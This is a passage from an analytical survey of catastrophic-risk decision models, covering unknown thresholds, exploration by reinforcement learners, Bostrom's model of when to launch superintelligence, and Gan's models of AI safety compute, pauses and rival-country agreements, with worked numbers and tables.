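Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100 steps. The first step has a 1% chance of crossing it. After 40 safe steps the threshold must be among the remaining 60, so the next step carries a risk of 1.7%, and after 90 safe steps it carries 10%. Each safe step therefore raises the risk of the next one, whereas under a constant hazard of unknown size it would lower the estimated risk. This result depends on the prior. If the chance that the threshold lies above level y is 1/y, the next step from level 40 carries a risk of 1 in 41, and the risk keeps falling as y grows.

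If crossing the threshold causes the catastrophe at once, people can safely stay at any level they have already tried. Suppose each step raises the value of the future by 2%, and the threshold is again somewhere in the next 100 steps. One more step raises expected value until its risk reaches 1.96%, so people who maximise expected value stop after 49 steps, having run a total risk of 49%.

Standing still is less safe if the catastrophe comes with a delay, as in a model by Matti Liski and François Salanié, or if crossing the threshold raises the hazard rate from then on, as in a model by Louise Guillouet and David Martimort. People may then already have crossed the threshold without knowing it. A pause gives them information about the steps they have taken. If a step had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and the catastrophe would follow after 20 years on average, 20 years without a catastrophe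 lower the chance that they have crossed it to 0.37%. People who take another step every year never get that information in time. But finding out that they have crossed the threshold helps people only if they can still go back.

### An agent that never stops exploring

In 2021, the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved that an asymptotically optimal reinforcement learner is certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated. A reinforcement learner is a program that chooses actions by learning which ones lead to reward. It is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its choices eventually become as good as those of someone who knew the environment from the start. The proof assumes that the true environment never lets the learner come arbitrarily close to the highest possible reward.

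An untried action might always lead to something better. To be sure of finding it in every possible environment, the learner has to keep trying everything it can do, including actions that would destroy it. It avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to take those actions.

The finite-sum theorem shows the conflict in a simpler case. Suppose an agent tries something untested in period t with probability 1/t, and each trial has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal. The agent would keep making trials forever if it survived, so one of them will eventually kill it. If it tries something untested with probability 1/t² instead, it makes about 1.6 trials on average and has a 99.8% chance of surviving forever, but it may never discover the best action.

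Cohen and colleagues' result implies that in a world with permanent traps, a society cannot guarantee both that it will test every possibility itself and that it will survive. The result does not show that all learning is fatal, because someone who can study a danger from outside, or learn from a more experienced mentor, need not try everything.

### When to take one dangerous step

Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence treats the launch as a single risky step that becomes safer while people wait. In the meantime, some of them die of ordinary causes. A simple version of this model has an exact answer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and σ the rate at which the risk of the launch falls. To maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, they should launch when the risk has fallen to

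(m₀ − m₁)/(σ + m₀)

In the table, m₀ is 1 in 40 and m₁ is 1 in 1,400, as Bostrom assumes, and launching today carries a 50% risk. The last column is for a planner who cares only about humanity's long-run survival and does not discount. She faces a background existential risk of 0.1% a year, which a successful launch would end.

| Yearly rate at which the risk falls | Best launch for people now alive | Best launch for long-run survival |
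|---|---|---|
| 1% | now, at 50% risk | after 170 years, at 9% |
| 5% | after 8.7 years, at 32% | after 65 years, at 2% |
| 10% | after 9.5 years, at 19% | after 39 years, at 1% |
| 50% | after 4.8 years, at 4.6% | after 11 years, at 0.2% |
| 200% | after 1.9 years, at 1.2% | after 3.5 years, at 0.05% |

For people now alive, the best wait before launch is longest when safety progresses at an intermediate rate, as Bostrom also finds. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Faster progress always lowers the acceptable risk at launch, even when it shortens the wait. Bostrom had planned a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, but writes in a forum post that it "might never get done".

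If the launch would only lengthen lives, a higher discount rate favours delaying it, because centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts for almost as much as before. If it would also make life much better, a higher discount rate favours launching sooner.

Bostrom also considers the case where people can test the system. They begin by giving equal credence to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. They run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing that test. The best plan is then to launch earlier if the tests go well and later if they go badly, rather than on a fixed date. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after the full system is built, when researchers can examine it directly, so a short pause at that point is often best. He notes that tests are valuable only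 if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

### Pacing AI when nobody knows what safety research achieves

How long to wait therefore depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's model of an AI company, which gave the condition for a useful pause earlier, takes this as the main unknown. He uses the same hazard equation in three papers:

δ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S)

F is the capability of the company's best model, from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. h(F) is the state risk at each capability level, and k(F) is the transition risk per unit of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

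None of the numbers in the equation is a measurement.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes top experts | 18 months | judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of permanent loss of control at full speed | 75% | judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| The same chance under strict safety rules | 40% | judgement of the AI Futures Project, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause |
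| Delay before a rival catches up | 12 months | judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Growth of computing power | doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Use of computing power | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| State risk as a share of total hazard | half | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of S at the usual effort | 0.086 a month | fitted by Gan to the 40% |

In the first paper, a regulator wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month and that no advance will come more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 57 times that ceiling, so safety knowledge (S) has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety, S would grow by only 0.236 a month and take 17.2 months to reach that level. The deadline allows 30 months, so no rule can keep both promises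 if safety research is less than about 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

One plan keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends the first year on safety alone, then follows the original path of development a year late. Development now takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, because computing power has quadrupled in the meantime. The rest goes to safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan's results do not show whether another plan would work between 57% and 69%.

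The monthly ceiling alone gives little protection. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months results in a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan is much safer because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

If safety research achieves nothing, cutting the computing power for capability research enough to use up the 12 months would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power would accumulate during the pause and the company would then pass through the most dangerous levels faster. That result assumes that faster progress does not make each step riskier.

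Early safety work is usually best in these papers because it protects every later model. But if research productivity triples as models get stronger, and half of what people learn at the start is obsolete by the end, the best time for a year's pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks when customers should make a fixed sacrifice for safety. If they give up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months and the safety effort is constant, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the same sacrifice at the start lowers it to 51%. In the growth models, by contrast, people spend more on safety as they get richer. The results differ because Gan assumes that a lost service counts the same at every date, that the danger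 ends with the 18 months, and that learning depends on the share of computing power used for safety rather than the amount.

He then compares 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In ten of them, the regulator can fix one constant division of computing power in advance and do at most 0.15 percentage points worse than if she had known the truth. Learning more about the productivity of research would change her estimate of the risk but hardly change what she should do, so she has little reason to wait for that information. The exception is safety research that also speeds up capability, where not knowing about this effect can make her result up to 5.9 points worse.

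A pause between rival countries may not stay workable for long. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, partly because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But its computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years it could cheat and catch up in 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond. With the national payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan assumes, both countries have reason to keep the agreement until month 18.9. Joint safety research extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not work even at the start.

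### How news should change the path of risk

New information can change how much risk people should accept, both now and later. In the next table, people are assumed to maximise expected value and the gains from taking risks are assumed to be temporary, unless otherwise noted.

| News | Risk to accept now | Risk to accept later | When the direction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is lower than people thought | lower, but they also do more of the risky activity | lower, by less than the estimate fell | γ is below 1, or a technology becomes just safe enough to use |
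| Safety research is more productive | lower | lower | research also speeds up the danger, or people postpone safety work until it is more productive |
| The future is more valuable | lower | lower until the extra value arrives | people can reach the extra value only by taking the risk |
| ρ is lower | lower | lower | the risky step would lengthen lives or end another danger |
| The future is longer | lower if ρ is small | lower, but rising as the end approaches | people can reach the later end only by taking the risk |

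When people lower their estimate of the hazard, they can give up less for safety, so they use some of the improvement to consume more. Suppose people in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model learn that every activity is half as dangerous as they thought. If they are already sacrificing consumption for safety, the hazard they choose falls by only 13%, with the simulation's values for γ and β and the value of the future held fixed. If γ were 0.5, it would rise by 26%. If they have not yet started making sacrifices, the hazard halves, but they also start making them later.

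Good news can also raise total risk if it leads people to start something they would otherwise have avoided. For example, Jones's log-utility planner turns the AI on at an annual risk of 1% but not at 2%.

**More productive safety research** means that risk must fall further before a dangerous step becomes acceptable, as the launch example showed, though the wait can be shorter. People who expect research to become more productive only later have a reason to postpone both the safety work and the dangerous step. If they postpone only the safety work, they run more risk in the meantime.

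**A more valuable future** lowers the acceptable risk most before the extra value arrives. Suppose ρ is 0.1% a year and people discover that life will be twice as good from year 200 on. The value of the future rises from 1,000 units to about 1,820, so the risk worth taking today for 1% of a year's welfare falls by 45%. After year 200, 1% of a year's welfare is also worth twice as much, so the acceptable risk returns to its old level. If the gain from taking a risk is instead a fixed percentage increase in the value of the whole future, news about that value never changes the acceptable risk.

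**A lower ρ** usually reduces the acceptable risk at every date, often much more than any other news in the table does. In the growth model with γ above 1, it lowers the whole path of acceptable risk but does not change how fast that risk falls in the long run. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a lower ρ slows adoption.

**A longer future** hardly changes the risk that a planner with a ρ of 2% would accept. Without discounting, the acceptable risk depends on how many years remain. For a gain of 1% of a year's welfare, it is 0.001% with 1,000 years left, 0.01% with 100 and 0.1% with ten. If the end date is known, the acceptable risk therefore rises as that date approaches, and postponing the end lowers the acceptable risk at every date before the original end.

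People may also have reason to accept more risk later simply because they expect to learn. In the first example, suppose p is 20% and the available test catches half of all dangerous technologies. People should then take no risk in the first period. If the technology passes the test, p falls to 11%, and they should accept a 2.2% risk of catastrophe in the second period.
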